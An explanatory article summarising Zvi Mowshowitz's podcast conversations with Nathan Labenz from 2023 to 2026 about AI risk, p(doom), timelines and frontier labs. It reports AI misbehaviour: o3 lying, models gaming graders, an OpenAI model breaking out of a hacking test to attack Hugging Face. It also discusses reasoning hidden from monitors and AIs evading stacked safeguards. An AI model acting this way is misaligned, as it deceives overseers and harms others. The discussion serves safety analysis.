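# Zvi Mowshowitz's conversations with Nathan Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution

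## What are these conversations, and what case for worry did they start from?

The Cognitive Revolution is a podcast about artificial intelligence (AI) hosted by Nathan Labenz, an AI entrepreneur. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, has been a recurring guest since July 2023. They discuss the AI news of the past weeks or months and what it means for safety, the companies building AI and government policy. Both are keen users of AI who think it could end in catastrophe for humanity.

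In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, Mowshowitz told Labenz that he first encountered AI risk through a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about it, and the economist Robin Hanson. They were debating "foom", the idea that an AI near human level might improve itself far beyond that level almost at once. Mowshowitz expected things to go badly by default, but he thought his math was too weak for the theoretical work of the time and left it to others. He was a competitive gamer, then a trader, and in 2020 he began writing about COVID, because writing is how he works out what he thinks. When the pandemic receded, he joked on Twitter that weekly AI posts would replace his weekly COVID posts. Readers liked the idea, and he was soon writing more than 10,000 words a week.

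Labenz followed the same debate around 2007 and also concluded that the mathematics was beyond him. He has stayed closer to the practical side, and in April 2025 he was advising three companies on how to use AI, for a few hours a month each. He listens to podcasts at double speed, while Mowshowitz can barely manage 1.3 times and finds it absurd that anyone would listen to his posts when they could read them.

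Their first conversation was a survey of Mowshowitz's worldview. For the second, Labenz arranged the recent news around "live players", the companies still able to shape the race to the most advanced AI, and the arrangement stuck. Two other questions kept coming back. One is p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI kills humanity or permanently takes away its control over the future. The other is what is "virtuous to do now", for individuals and for the field. Most episodes run to about three hours:

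- 11 July 2023: *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*.
- Summer 2023: *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta*, the first news review.
- Late September 2023: *OpenAI, Amazon's Anthropic Investment, and the Roman Empire with Zvi Mowshowitz*.
- February 2024: *OpenAI Sora, Google Gemini, and Meta with Zvi Mowshowitz*, in which he explains why he then preferred Google's Gemini to its rivals.
- May 2024, in two parts: one on product launches at Google and OpenAI, then *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus*.
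- November 2024: *Zvi's POV*, on six months of news, including Donald Trump's election.
- 21 April 2025: *Is o3 AGI?*, on a new OpenAI model. AGI is artificial general intelligence, for Mowshowitz a system that can do all the cognitive work humans do.
- 6 September 2025: *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*. RL is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well.
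- 18 December 2025: a short slot in *AI 2025 → 2026 Live Show*, which packed nine conversations into under two hours.
- 19 March 2026: *Zvi's Mic Works!*.
- August 2026, recorded on the 4th: *Pick Your Poison*.

The show numbers Mowshowitz's appearances inconsistently. Labenz called April 2025 the ninth, September 2025 the tenth and March 2026 the twelfth, which works if the December live show was the eleventh. But the written notes for August 2026 label that appearance the eleventh, when by his count it would be the thirteenth. His count also implies eight appearances before April 2025, but the list has only seven.

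At the start of the April 2025 episode, Mowshowitz said "The posts are canon," meaning that the blog holds what he thinks after reflection and the podcast what he thinks off the cuff. That is a reason to give any single spoken remark less weight than positions he repeats over several years. Software produced the recent transcripts, and the show warns of errors in wording and in who is speaking.

### The July 2023 argument

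In July 2023, Labenz asked Mowshowitz for his overall view of AI. Mowshowitz began by saying that large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, were incredibly useful and "almost entirely positive" in their present state. He also said that most fears about their misuse were overblown.

In the second conversation, Mowshowitz explained why he was so relaxed about them. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, had put GPT-4, the strongest model of the day, at roughly the level of a well-read undergraduate. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and values its makers or users intend.) Labenz called GPT-4 human-level but not human-like. Mowshowitz put it well below human level, and said that he and Leike were measuring different things. Leike meant average performance over a wide range of tasks, where GPT-4's enormous knowledge helped it. Mowshowitz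 meant what the system could do at its best if someone worked to develop it, and he thought it could not improve itself, compete for resources or manipulate people.

Mowshowitz readily agreed that present AI has what he calls mundane utility, or everyday usefulness. He estimated that if a model could do the easiest 80% of his job 80% well, he would be about three times as productive. That is roughly right, since the model would do 64% of the work (0.8 × 0.8), leaving him 36% and raising his output about 2.8 times.

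Mowshowitz's worry begins when AI stops being a tool and becomes what he called a "rival optimization engine", something better than people at steering the world towards a target. Such a system could copy itself, run faster than a human, draw on close to limitless memory, and absorb far more data than anyone could read. He argued that without great care, and almost by default, everyone dies or humanity loses control over its future. He thought a slower transition was more likely than a sudden one ("foom"), but his argument didn't depend on which happened, because he saw ways for either to go wrong.

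Mowshowitz argued that a capable system would do harm because people will give it "maximalist" goals, such as making the most money, getting the most dates, or adding one more decimal place of certainty that a task has succeeded. More power and resources almost always help with such goals, so a good optimiser seeks them. He added that selection alone will favour power-seeking if the systems that spread are the ones that persuade people to run more copies of them, or that gather resources well. This second argument seems the stronger of the two, because it would apply even if every user asked for something modest.

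He also didn't think anyone knew how to set a system's priorities reliably. Developers could not fully do it even with the models of 2023, which were less intelligent than their makers and were not working against them. A stronger system would find any gap a fix had left. Techniques tested on harmless systems are most likely to fail when a system first becomes dangerous, and humanity, which usually learns by trial and error, may not get the chance to recover from a mistake at that point.

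He thought people most often skip the last step. Many who discuss alignment treat it as "some sort of weird Boolean", either on or off, and assume that everything is fine once it is on. But even if an AI does what it is told, people still have to settle what to tell it, who decides, and how to enforce the decision. Many obedient AIs would also be competing on behalf of different people, and Mowshowitz did not see why that should end well for humans. He guessed that about half of the futures in which humanity loses involve outright failure to align the systems. In the other half, people succeed at alignment in the usual sense and then specify something that dooms them anyway.

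He was still making this point three years later. In the August 2026 episode he said that a 95% chance of solving alignment does not make p(doom) 5%; it makes 5% the lowest it can be. The arithmetic is simple. Write *a* for the chance that alignment succeeds and *d* for the chance of disaster even so. Then

p(doom) = (1 − *a*) + *a* × *d*.

With *a* at 0.95 and *d* at zero, the answer is 5%. If competition among aligned systems went fatally wrong one time in five, it would be 24%. (The formula does assume that every failure of alignment is fatal. A failure that people catch and repair would bring the number down, possibly below his floor.)

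Labenz did little to challenge the argument. He summarised it as the claim that a more powerful general-purpose optimiser is inherently dangerous, even if you get to set it up, and said he had never heard one good reason to dismiss the concern. Mowshowitz was more careful, and said he was almost certainly thinking poorly about some of the steps. In 2023 he had little evidence from real systems for the step about goals. By August 2026, an OpenAI model had broken out of a test of its hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Labenz took the year's events to show that the safety community had been right to worry about AIs taking extreme actions in pursuit of arbitrary goals. The incident supports the claim about goals, but gives much less support to the claim about competition among well-behaved systems, which still rests on reasoning about incentives.

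### Whom to persuade

In the July 2023 episode, Labenz ranked the people worth convincing to act on the possible danger. He put perhaps a hundred decision-makers at the leading AI companies first, followed by about 10,000 policymakers and as many researchers, then the commentators and investors who argue in public, and finally the general public.

Mowshowitz broadly agreed about the top. If he could win over one person, he would choose Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who he said mattered more "in this sense" than Joe Biden, then the US president. His next choices were Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He had practical doubts about Biden because the issues are technical, a president has many demands on his time, and many people in the American system can block things. But a few minutes later he said it would be "huge" if someone like Biden spoke out.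 He probably thought a president would be hard to convince but very valuable once convinced.

Mowshowitz was warier of appealing to the public. He thought frightened voters might demand limits on useful everyday AI while leaving the training of the most advanced models alone, which would make life worse without making anyone safer. He put more faith in a few respected researchers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three often called the godfathers of AI, had recently gone public with their alarm, and he thought that if the third, Yann LeCun of Meta, joined them, it would change the whole situation. He wrote his own posts for readers who could absorb dense material and explain it to others, and he knew he had at least one such reader at each of several major labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

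But winning over the chief executive might not be enough, because a company's staff largely determine what it does. Mowshowitz thought Altman understood the danger fairly well but had not built a culture of safety among the people he hired. Amodei had built one at Anthropic, though Mowshowitz was not convinced that Amodei understood the problem any better. Ten months later, several members of OpenAI's safety staff resigned, including Leike, which fit Mowshowitz's diagnosis well. The second May 2024 episode covered the gap between OpenAI's leadership and its safety culture.

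The ranking of Altman above the president has held up less well. The US government belongs nearer the top of the list because it can suspend AI companies' models. In 2026 it suspended two of Anthropic's, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, before allowing them back. News reports of the episode are listed with the August 2026 conversation.

### How the two men use AI

Labenz regularly asks Mowshowitz how he uses AI at work, and the answer has changed. In July 2023 Mowshowitz said, "The writing is all me." Models summarised his subjects badly and could not match his style, but he used GPT-4, Bing and Anthropic's Claude to track down quotations, test his intuitions and supply examples. When he wanted ten more things that, like democracy, are terrible except for all the alternatives, Claude gave him five really good ones. Labenz was then dictating drafts into his phone while pushing his children's stroller,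 and after two or three rounds of correction he would have something about 80% finished. Mowshowitz saw no gain in that for himself because his bottleneck was absorbing the information, not drafting.

Coding changed first. In the September 2023 episode, Labenz described adding a feature to an app in a framework he had never used, perhaps ten times faster than he could have alone, and Mowshowitz said he was tempted to start building tools. By the November 2024 episode, Mowshowitz was building them, and he told Labenz that Claude was about ten times as useful to him inside Cursor, an AI code editor, as without it. He was unimpressed by o1-preview, OpenAI's new "reasoning" model, which he compared to a student who works hard on every assignment but isn't very bright. Labenz disagreed because he had found it useful for advice on how to restructure a program.

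The first real change to Mowshowitz's working day appears in the March 2026 episode. He had built a browser extension that moves quotations, links and formatting around. It saved him about an hour a day, and he valued it just as much for not interrupting his train of thought. He had also begun to trust AI search. He used to check nearly every answer, but now he accepted many without checking when a mistake would matter little, especially if two models gave the same answer.

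By August 2026, Claude Fable was checking each of Mowshowitz's finished posts for typos, conceptual errors, facts to verify and points where it disagrees. The check takes about half an hour, so the posts come out later, but they are better. One reader wrote that it was weird to see them without typos. He tried OpenAI's Sol for the same job but dropped it because at least half the errors it reported with 99% confidence weren't errors.

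He still writes every word himself. In 2023 the reason he stressed was that the models were bad at writing. Now he says he would refuse help even from a model that could do it, "because the writing is how you think".

Labenz has handed more over to AI, and has the same trouble with time. Listeners enjoy the AI-generated song he now makes for every episode, but making it slows him down. He has also been feeding a model the posts he has liked on X, so that it has the current news when it reviews his drafts. Mowshowitz called the idea "potentially genius" but warned that when an AI editor fails to recognise a reference, many readers will probably miss it too, and a model that has been given everything the author has read can no longer flag such references.

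## How likely did Mowshowitz think disaster was, and what moved the estimate?

In the July 2023 episode, Mowshowitz put his p(doom) at 50%, but he called this the number he gives when he has to guess and asked what anyone would do differently with a better estimate. He said someone at 5% might start weighing the risk against the benefits of AI, while someone at 99% can't hope for a good outcome by carrying on as before. But he thought very few actions make sense at 10% and not at 90%, or the reverse, because the stakes are so much larger than that ninefold difference in probability.

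This argument seems right for cheap precautions. A safety measure worth a thousand times its cost if the chance of disaster is 90% is still worth about a hundred times its cost if the chance is 10%. The argument is weaker for something as expensive as a long halt to AI development, where a ninefold difference in the probability could easily determine whether the halt is worthwhile.

In the second May 2024 episode, Mowshowitz said there was "a very good chance" of things going badly if nobody worked to prevent it. He thought GPT-5, which OpenAI had yet to release, probably wouldn't threaten humanity's existence, but he put only one "nine" on that (at least 90%, but less than 99%) and thought anyone who put more than two was crazy. GPT-5 came out in the summer of 2025 without a catastrophe, as he had expected, so the outcome is little evidence of how good his estimates are.

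By the April 2025 episode his p(doom) had risen to 0.7. He said it would have been higher if he hadn't doubted his own reasoning and if other people hadn't been consistently more optimistic. When Labenz asked about the other 30%, Mowshowitz said his main hope was that superintelligence might take a while. He was also glad that models were misbehaving early, harmlessly and without covering their tracks, and he hoped that people could use AI to find better solutions in time.

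After that, his stated estimate stayed at about 70%. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines*, from September 2025, he leaned higher, but not enough to say 0.8. He said "seventy-ish" in the March 2026 episode and was still using 70% in the August 2026 episode. He gives only one significant digit, so 0.7 covers everything from 65% to 75%. His reasons are therefore more informative than the number, which can stay the same even when his view shifts by several points.

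Labenz avoids giving a precise estimate of his own. In 2023 he said that even the low end of his range was high enough to worry him, and that he didn't want to waste effort on false precision. In April 2025 he said he shared the broad sense that p(doom) was rising. Earlier models had seemed to grasp human values very well, but heavier reinforcement learning was now producing models that were more powerful and visibly worse behaved.

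### Reinforcement learning

OpenAI had just released o3, which Mowshowitz thought was a great and very useful model but misaligned, though not catastrophically. It made things up, defended them when users challenged it, and sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was faking. In OpenAI's own tests, it made about twice as many false statements as the previous model. Mowshowitz was discouraged that OpenAI released it even though the signs of misalignment were in plain view.

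In September 2025 he explained how he thought this happens. On a coding task, a model can sometimes get a grader to approve and reward its work by writing a line that simply reports success. If the grader approves even a small share of such tricks, the model learns to cheat when it would otherwise fail, although doing the job properly still works better. Developers had since fixed the worst of these mistakes, but he expected more capable models to find subtler tricks and to get better at telling which ones a grader would catch.

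This led Mowshowitz to predict that misbehaviour will decline just before everything goes wrong, because models will have learned not to misbehave where anyone might notice. Labenz had described a milder future in which models take on longer tasks and misbehave less and less often, though the rare failures do more damage. A falling rate of misbehaviour is consistent with both predictions, so it can't show which is right.

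It also explains why Mowshowitz has little faith in "defence in depth", which means stacking many imperfect safeguards in the hope that one catches what the others miss. Labenz raised it because Holden Karnofsky, who works on AI risk, had suggested that it might be enough to muddle through. Mowshowitz replied that the safeguards would fail together, because a system clever enough to get round one is probably clever enough to hide its plans from the rest, and it would act only when it expected to succeed. He granted that safeguards could allow a little time for something better. His objection is persuasive for a system far more capable than its overseers, but less so for one that is only slightly more capable and has to guess which checks exist.

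He mainly compared two Anthropic models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4. It seemed to him that Opus 3 wanted to be good, and in experiments it resisted changes to its values far more than other models did. He thought Opus 4 had lost some of this because Anthropic used a lot of reinforcement learning to make it a good coding agent. In his view, "everything impacts everything" in training, so rewarding a model for completing tasks changes its whole character. He suggested taking the untuned version of Opus 4, training it the way Anthropic trained Opus 3, and letting it pass any coding request to a sibling model.

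That would be a fair test. The comparison he already had was much weaker, because it involved one model of each kind and Anthropic presumably changed other things between them. He also didn't think Opus 3 was the ideal, because it wasn't "corrigible", meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down, and he thought developers could give that up only once.

The most serious evidence was the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face in 2026. In their conversation that August, Labenz suggested that the less careless OpenAI had been, the more frightening the model was. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had been extremely careless, and he was half grateful that the failure had appeared while it was still fairly harmless.

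But he cared much more that the model tried than how far it got. He thought security controls should almost never have to stop an AI from hacking, because a well-aligned AI wouldn't attempt it. When some people replied that the model had merely followed instructions, he answered that an AI would also be following instructions if it turned the world into paperclips because someone asked for paperclips.

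Labenz asked whether the model had really known that nobody wanted this. Mowshowitz backed off a little, saying that it would have answered correctly within seconds if asked, but that it may never have considered the question. He blamed OpenAI's reliance on reinforcement learning, though he admitted that he couldn't see how the company had trained the model. The incident is therefore good evidence that a capable model can go to extremes to raise a score, but weaker evidence about the cause.

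### Training on a model's thoughts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning shows a plan to cheat, an obvious fix is to penalise the model for it. Mowshowitz calls this the "most forbidden technique".

Mowshowitz compared penalising a model for its written reasoning to punishing a boy who writes in his journal that he plans to steal cookies. The boy stops writing it down and goes on stealing. Labenz cited an OpenAI study with much the same result. When researchers penalised scheming in a model's written reasoning, its behaviour improved at first. Later the cheating came back, but it no longer appeared in the reasoning.

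Mowshowitz extends the rule to interpretability tools, which read a model's internal signals. Developers may use them to study or monitor a model, but should never use what they find to train it. He also opposes letting models think in a form that people can't read, however efficient it is.

The two rules can conflict. Labenz pointed out that reinforcement learning sometimes makes the written reasoning drift into odd phrases or another language without anyone intending it. Developers can't train the drift away without breaking the first rule. Mowshowitz agreed that this was a real conflict and had no solution.

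Labenz had seen such drift himself when Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, switched from English to Chinese while he was using it. FutureHouse, a research organisation, had found very strange passages in the reasoning of a model it trained on chemistry problems. Mowshowitz's worst case was reasoning that reads as ordinary English but contains a hidden code. Unlike odd phrases, such a code would not warn a reader that something is wrong. He considered reading the reasoning one of the few monitoring methods that still worked reasonably well.

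Labenz tested the rule in March 2026 with Goodfire, an interpretability company he said he very much admired. Goodfire had used a signal from inside a model to train the model to make fewer things up. Holly Elmore, the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, had attacked the company for it, and one employee had quit. Mowshowitz thought both were right.

Labenz relayed the defence he had heard from Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist. McGrath agreed that the crude version of the technique teaches a model to evade the detector. Goodfire had instead run its detector on a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training couldn't lower its penalty just by rearranging its internals. The method had worked in that experiment. McGrath didn't think anyone should use it on frontier systems yet, but with so little time left, he wanted to learn whatever he could. Labenz thought the question called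 for experiments and that a ban on all such work might be too broad.

Mowshowitz was unmoved. He argued that if the method works on a small model, someone will use it on a large one, and that nothing else important can come of the research. He compared it to digging up a buried superweapon to make sure nobody uses it. He was also confident that a frozen copy wouldn't help with a sufficiently advanced model, but he didn't explain the technical reasons. His point about imitation is strong, since AI companies copy what works. His technical claim needs an argument, because the OpenAI study tested a different set-up. A model could still learn to write text that fools the frozen copy, but only experiments can show how easily.

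Mowshowitz objected to only some of what Goodfire hoped to do. He was fine with choosing what to teach a model and in what order, but he opposed using readings of the model's internals to decide how to change them.

### A model that wants to become better

The best news for Mowshowitz was Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why. His hope for it starts from the problem that if each generation of AI helps build the next and tries to pass on its values exactly, any error makes the copy worse, and the errors add up over generations until the original values are gone. He thought OpenAI's approach, which relies more on rules, had this flaw.

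A model that wants to become *better* might correct the errors instead. In March 2026 he said he had seen signs of this in Claude. He called the tendency a "basin" because a system near it would keep moving towards the centre, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. He noted that some people also want to be good and want to want it more. He was also pleased that well-aligned models had turned out to be more useful, because he had long feared that safety would make models perform much worse.

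Mowshowitz thought that left humanity with a decent chance of avoiding disaster, though still less than even. He weighed the good news against the speed of AI progress and the US government's conflict with Anthropic, and called the net effect a wash.

Six months earlier, Labenz had found the weak spot in this idea when he asked whether AIs that can rewrite their own constitution might come to think differently about humans. Mowshowitz answered that developers must make them not want to, and make them want to strengthen that commitment over time. His answer mostly describes what a solution would have to do. When Labenz asked in March for the strongest evidence that the basin exists, Mowshowitz said the results were evidence enough and mentioned the work of Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who studies the characters of models, but he didn't name a particular experiment.

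In August 2026 the constitution was still one of his sources of hope, and he thought Anthropic had gained enormously from its work on it. But he said that Claude "did not cover itself in glory" in that year's incidents, and that Anthropic was using enough reinforcement learning to cause many of the problems he had warned about. Because Anthropic mixes the two methods, we can't tell from Claude's misbehaviour whether the constitution was too weak or the reinforcement learning undid it. The misbehaviour also doesn't test whether good values would survive many rounds of self-improvement, the question that matters most to Mowshowitz.

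### Davidad's 5%

David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, until recently ran a British government research programme on making AI provably safe. He used to be about as worried as Mowshowitz. In the *Alignment with Awakening* episode of The Cognitive Revolution, he explained why his p(doom) had fallen from between 70% and 80% in 2022 to under 5%.

Davidad thinks models learn a general scale from evil to good from human writing, and start out slightly on the good side. Training with a constitution moves them further toward good. Reinforcement learning against automatic checkers moves them back, and he blames it for o3's lying. Since customers don't want a model that lies, he expects the market to push companies towards training with a constitution. He still expects some rogue AIs, but thinks the good ones can prove things to each other and form a coalition against them.

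Much of his confidence comes from long conversations with models that seem wise to him, and he admits that he can't transfer this evidence to anyone else. His remaining 5% covers five dangers:

- he is simply wrong about AI wisdom;
- solar farms crowd out the land that grows food;
- someone uses AI to make a catastrophic biological weapon;
- a military strikes first with an unproven wonder weapon;
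- two strong but violent coalitions of AIs go to war.

Mowshowitz and Davidad differ partly because they define doom differently. Davidad is certain that biological humans will gradually lose power, and doesn't think this is necessarily bad. Mowshowitz counts a permanent loss of human control as doom, and by that definition Davidad's own forecast implies a p(doom) much higher than 5%.

When Labenz put the case to him in August 2026, Mowshowitz agreed that training with a constitution is more promising, and that it fails later and less stupidly. But after Claude's misbehaviour, he couldn't see how anyone could be 95% sure of it. He also distrusted any plan in which everyone "just" adopts the better method, because people never do. By his count, only two companies were at the frontier, and OpenAI seemed to be committing further to reinforcement learning.

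He also didn't trust the market to fix this. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, flattered its users so much that a loud group of them still demands its return. People knew that o3 lied but used it anyway because it was the best reasoner available. He conceded that customers do want reliability, that this had helped Anthropic, and that he himself left o3 as soon as other models were good enough. So misalignment does hurt a model in the market, but only weakly while that model is clearly the most capable.

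His last reply was the point about the 5% floor: disaster can still follow once alignment has succeeded. An invented number shows how much this matters. Suppose the chance of disaster despite successful alignment is 54%. (This isn't Mowshowitz's figure. It is what a p(doom) of 70% implies if half of it comes from failed alignment, which was roughly how he split the losses in 2023.) A 95% chance of alignment then gives

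0.05 + 0.95 × 0.54 ≈ 0.56.

Someone who accepted all of Davidad's optimism about alignment but none of his optimism about what comes next would therefore lower their estimate of disaster from 70% to only 56%. For the estimate to fall below 5%, both stages would have to be almost certain to go well. Even with a 98% chance of alignment, the chance of disaster afterwards would have to be about 3% or less.

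### Concentrated or dispersed power

Why might aligned AIs still lead to disaster? Mowshowitz's answer depends on who controls them, and he thinks every option is frightening.

In the first scenario, everyone has a powerful AI of their own. Mowshowitz argued in April 2025 that owners would get better results by giving their AIs broader goals and more freedom, and by interfering less, so owners who kept tight control would lose to those who didn't. Some people would also free their AIs on purpose, since he guessed that about 10% of people in tech actively want AIs to take over. The freed AIs would then outcompete everyone else for computing power and other resources, until humans no longer had what they need to survive. This could happen without anyone choosing it, even if people had solved every technical problem of controlling AI.

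If only one AI, or one group of AIs, really counts, many of these problems become much easier. Nobody has to worry about a more ruthless rival, so the system can be slower and less efficient, and it can leave some decisions to people. But some group has to decide what the system will and won't do, and nobody has a good way to choose that group or keep it honest.

"None of these decisions are good," Mowshowitz said in August 2026, and he thought most people were "picking their poison". In his view, they reject anything that concentrates power because they understand tyranny. Since they don't really understand superintelligence, they hope the problem it poses never comes up, and they don't notice that they have ruled out every way of solving it. Beyond slowing down, he had no answer that he expected anyone to like.

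In April 2025, Mowshowitz seemed to consider concentration of power the lesser danger. He said that history is full of rulers with too much power and "we're all still here". That offers little reassurance, because those rulers depended on soldiers and workers who could refuse to obey, and a ruler with capable AI might not need them.

Davidad proposes a compromise, a council of five to thirty-one centres of power whose AIs differ enough from one another that no single defector could do much harm. This would avoid a single ruler, but the members would still be rivals. Each would have the same reason as before to hand more and more control to its AIs, unless the members could hold each other to limits that required all of them to give something up.

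## How soon did they expect AGI, and which companies could build it?

In the summer 2023 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz said people wrongly think of human level as the peak for AI, when a system that works can always be made to work better. But he didn't think GPT-4 was a few fixes away from human level. Labenz expected developers to give GPT-4 a better memory and the ability to act as an agent within six months to a year, which he thought would bring it to roughly the level of a college undergraduate. Mowshowitz agreed that these additions were coming, but didn't think they would fix GPT-4's failure at anything truly original. He thought a problem that needs more raw intelligence than a system has quickly becomes impossible for it, however much it knows.

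Jan Leike of OpenAI was then planning to align a human-level AI researcher within four years. Mowshowitz pointed out that this assumed a far more powerful AI would exist by 2027.

By the November 2024 episode, many people were asking whether AI progress had stalled. Labenz was confused because the heads of the leading companies saw no fundamental barrier to AGI and expected to reach it in two or three years, while others said the era of scaling was over. Mowshowitz thought that simply scaling everything up was bringing diminishing gains, and that this was why OpenAI had turned to o1. The companies believed the new approach would get them to AGI, by some definition, reasonably soon.

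Mowshowitz doubted that o1-preview would get much better even if it could think for a thousand times as long. He added that he could be very wrong, and he probably was. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best models' scores to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arose. That was some months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so reasoning models may not fully explain the acceleration, but progress hadn't stalled.

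### Was o3 AGI?

Labenz opened the April 2025 episode of The Cognitive Revolution by asking whether AGI, and then recursive self-improvement, had arrived. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems speeding up the development of their successors, each generation faster than the last. Mowshowitz answered "no, and mostly no." He thought that o3 was much better than earlier models at using tools but not much more intelligent, and that it obviously couldn't do all the cognitive work that people do.

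The economist Tyler Cowen had called o3 AGI and asked how much more intelligent people expected AGI to be. Mowshowitz conceded that o3 would have astonished him two years earlier, but he thought Cowen was impressed because o3 excels at what Cowen does all day, gathering and connecting facts. Two of Cowen's test questions were why a certain artist's early paintings cost more than the later ones and how tariffs would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. Mowshowitz felt he could answer both well enough from general patterns, and he likened o3's additional details to an intern's briefing for a congressman.

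Labenz cited Google's AI co-scientist, a system that generates hypotheses and then criticises and ranks them. Google's researchers had asked it to explain an observation about drug-resistant bacteria. After about two days, its top hypothesis was one that a partner group of scientists had confirmed in experiments but not yet published. Labenz found it hard to see why this didn't mean that "geniuses in a data center" were arriving.

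Mowshowitz found it weird too. He suspected that people were bad at using the models to their full potential, and that with a billion dollars and the right staff he could get much more out of them. But someone would still have to run the experiments, so he didn't expect an explosion of progress without contact with the physical world. The co-scientist result is impressive, but people had picked the puzzle, and picking a good one is a large part of science.

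His "mostly" allowed for some exception on self-improvement. OpenAI had reported that o3 could complete more than 40% of a set of code changes that its research engineers had recently made. Yet Labenz noted that AI still couldn't reliably order a meal from DoorDash, which makes it hard to call it AGI. The two also discussed how much a superintelligence might influence a major national election.

### Longer timelines on steady progress

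In the September 2025 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz was puzzled that well-informed forecasters, including Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, were pushing back their AGI forecasts. GPT-5 was on trend or slightly above it, and the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every four months instead of every seven.

Mowshowitz said his own timelines had also grown "modestly longer", because the fastest scenarios had always depended on surprises, such as another invention as important as reasoning models, and none had come. He thought the chance of AGI in 2025 had fallen by a factor of ten or more in four months. He also thought the chances for 2026 and 2027 had dropped a lot, but the chance for 2030 had fallen only a little.

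An example with invented numbers shows how these can fit together. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 and a 60% chance of arriving by 2030. Then the year passes without a breakthrough, and the first figure falls to 0.5%. This rules out about 4.5 percentage points' worth of futures, all of them futures in which AGI came early. The chance for 2030 becomes

(0.60 − 0.045) / (1 − 0.045) ≈ 0.58.

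So the later chance drops by only two percentage points even when the near-term chance falls tenfold. Mowshowitz was annoyed that others, including White House officials, took GPT-5's clumsy launch as proof that AGI wasn't coming soon.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in early 2025 its models could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. A year later they could complete tasks that take 12 hours, so the task length had doubled about every four months.

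### The Olympiad gold medals

Mowshowitz and Labenz disagreed most about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students in which models from more than one company had just reached the gold-medal score. Labenz thought the results were an important sign that models trained on easily checked problems were learning to reason more generally, because the Olympiad requires written proofs, while most earlier mathematics tests required answers that a computer could check.

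Mowshowitz wasn't very impressed. The contest has six problems worth seven points each. The third and sixth are supposed to be extremely hard, but that year the third was easier than usual. The models solved the first five problems and scored nothing on the sixth, which gave them 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold.

He also argued that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. As a student he reached the USAMO, the round before selection for the American team, and believes he scored effectively zero. He practised with two students who later made the team. They solved old Olympiad problems that he couldn't, but when they showed him a proof, he could usually follow it and tell that it was right. Olympiad problems are also narrower than research. They need only high-school tools, and contestants know that a solution exists and can be found in the time allowed.

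He interpreted that summer's programming contest in much the same way. OpenAI's model had come second by finding a very good solution almost immediately, but then failed to improve on it as the human winner did. Mowshowitz thought the model would probably have placed lower if the contest had lasted longer.

Since then, AI systems have proved results that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. Mowshowitz's points about high-school tools and known solutions don't apply to those results, so Labenz seems to have judged the importance of the medals better. But Mowshowitz's point about checking still matters, because software can check a formal proof line by line. We can't infer much from even the new proofs about how well AI reasons where nobody can easily check the answer.

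### The middle game

In the March 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz said it felt as though AI had gone straight from the end of the beginning to the beginning of the end. Mowshowitz called it "the beginning of the middle game". He said humans had stopped writing the code, the leading companies were pulling away from one another, and the US government had started to pay attention, but people still made the central decisions and the world hadn't transformed.

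Some people expect progress to follow an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. Mowshowitz agreed that it must, because physics limits how much intelligence the universe can hold. He compared the argument to someone in ancient Athens pointing out that there is only so much technology to invent, which is true but would have been no use to an Athenian.

Labenz listed the companies' own dates: roughly 2027 for Dario Amodei, 2030 for Demis Hassabis, and March 2028 for OpenAI's fully automated AI researcher. He assumed Mowshowitz's estimate was somewhere in that range. Mowshowitz replied with signs to look for instead of a date. He said the endgame begins when AIs largely run their own development, so that it hardly matters which humans a company employs. A company's progress then depends on how advanced its AI already is and how much computing power it has. Meaningfully new models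 might arrive every month, then every week. Outside the companies, he would expect to see robot factories being built and governments intervening on a large scale.

He compared the situation in March to centaur chess, in which a human and a computer play as a team. A person with a coding agent was far better than the best person alone, but the agent alone made no progress.

Anthropic has since published figures that bear on his main sign, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which covers the share of the company's AI research and development done by AI. Soni (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, that Claude led 26% of that work in August, up from 1% in March. Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the work but wasn't fully autonomous in any of it. "Leads"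 means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), described the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI had done the work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The rise is too large to dismiss, but the 26% figure is uncertain because Claude was in effect grading its own contribution.

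In November, METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after 11 weeks of work and interviews with about 15 Anthropic employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning properly.

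METR's separate tests of public models suggest the same. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

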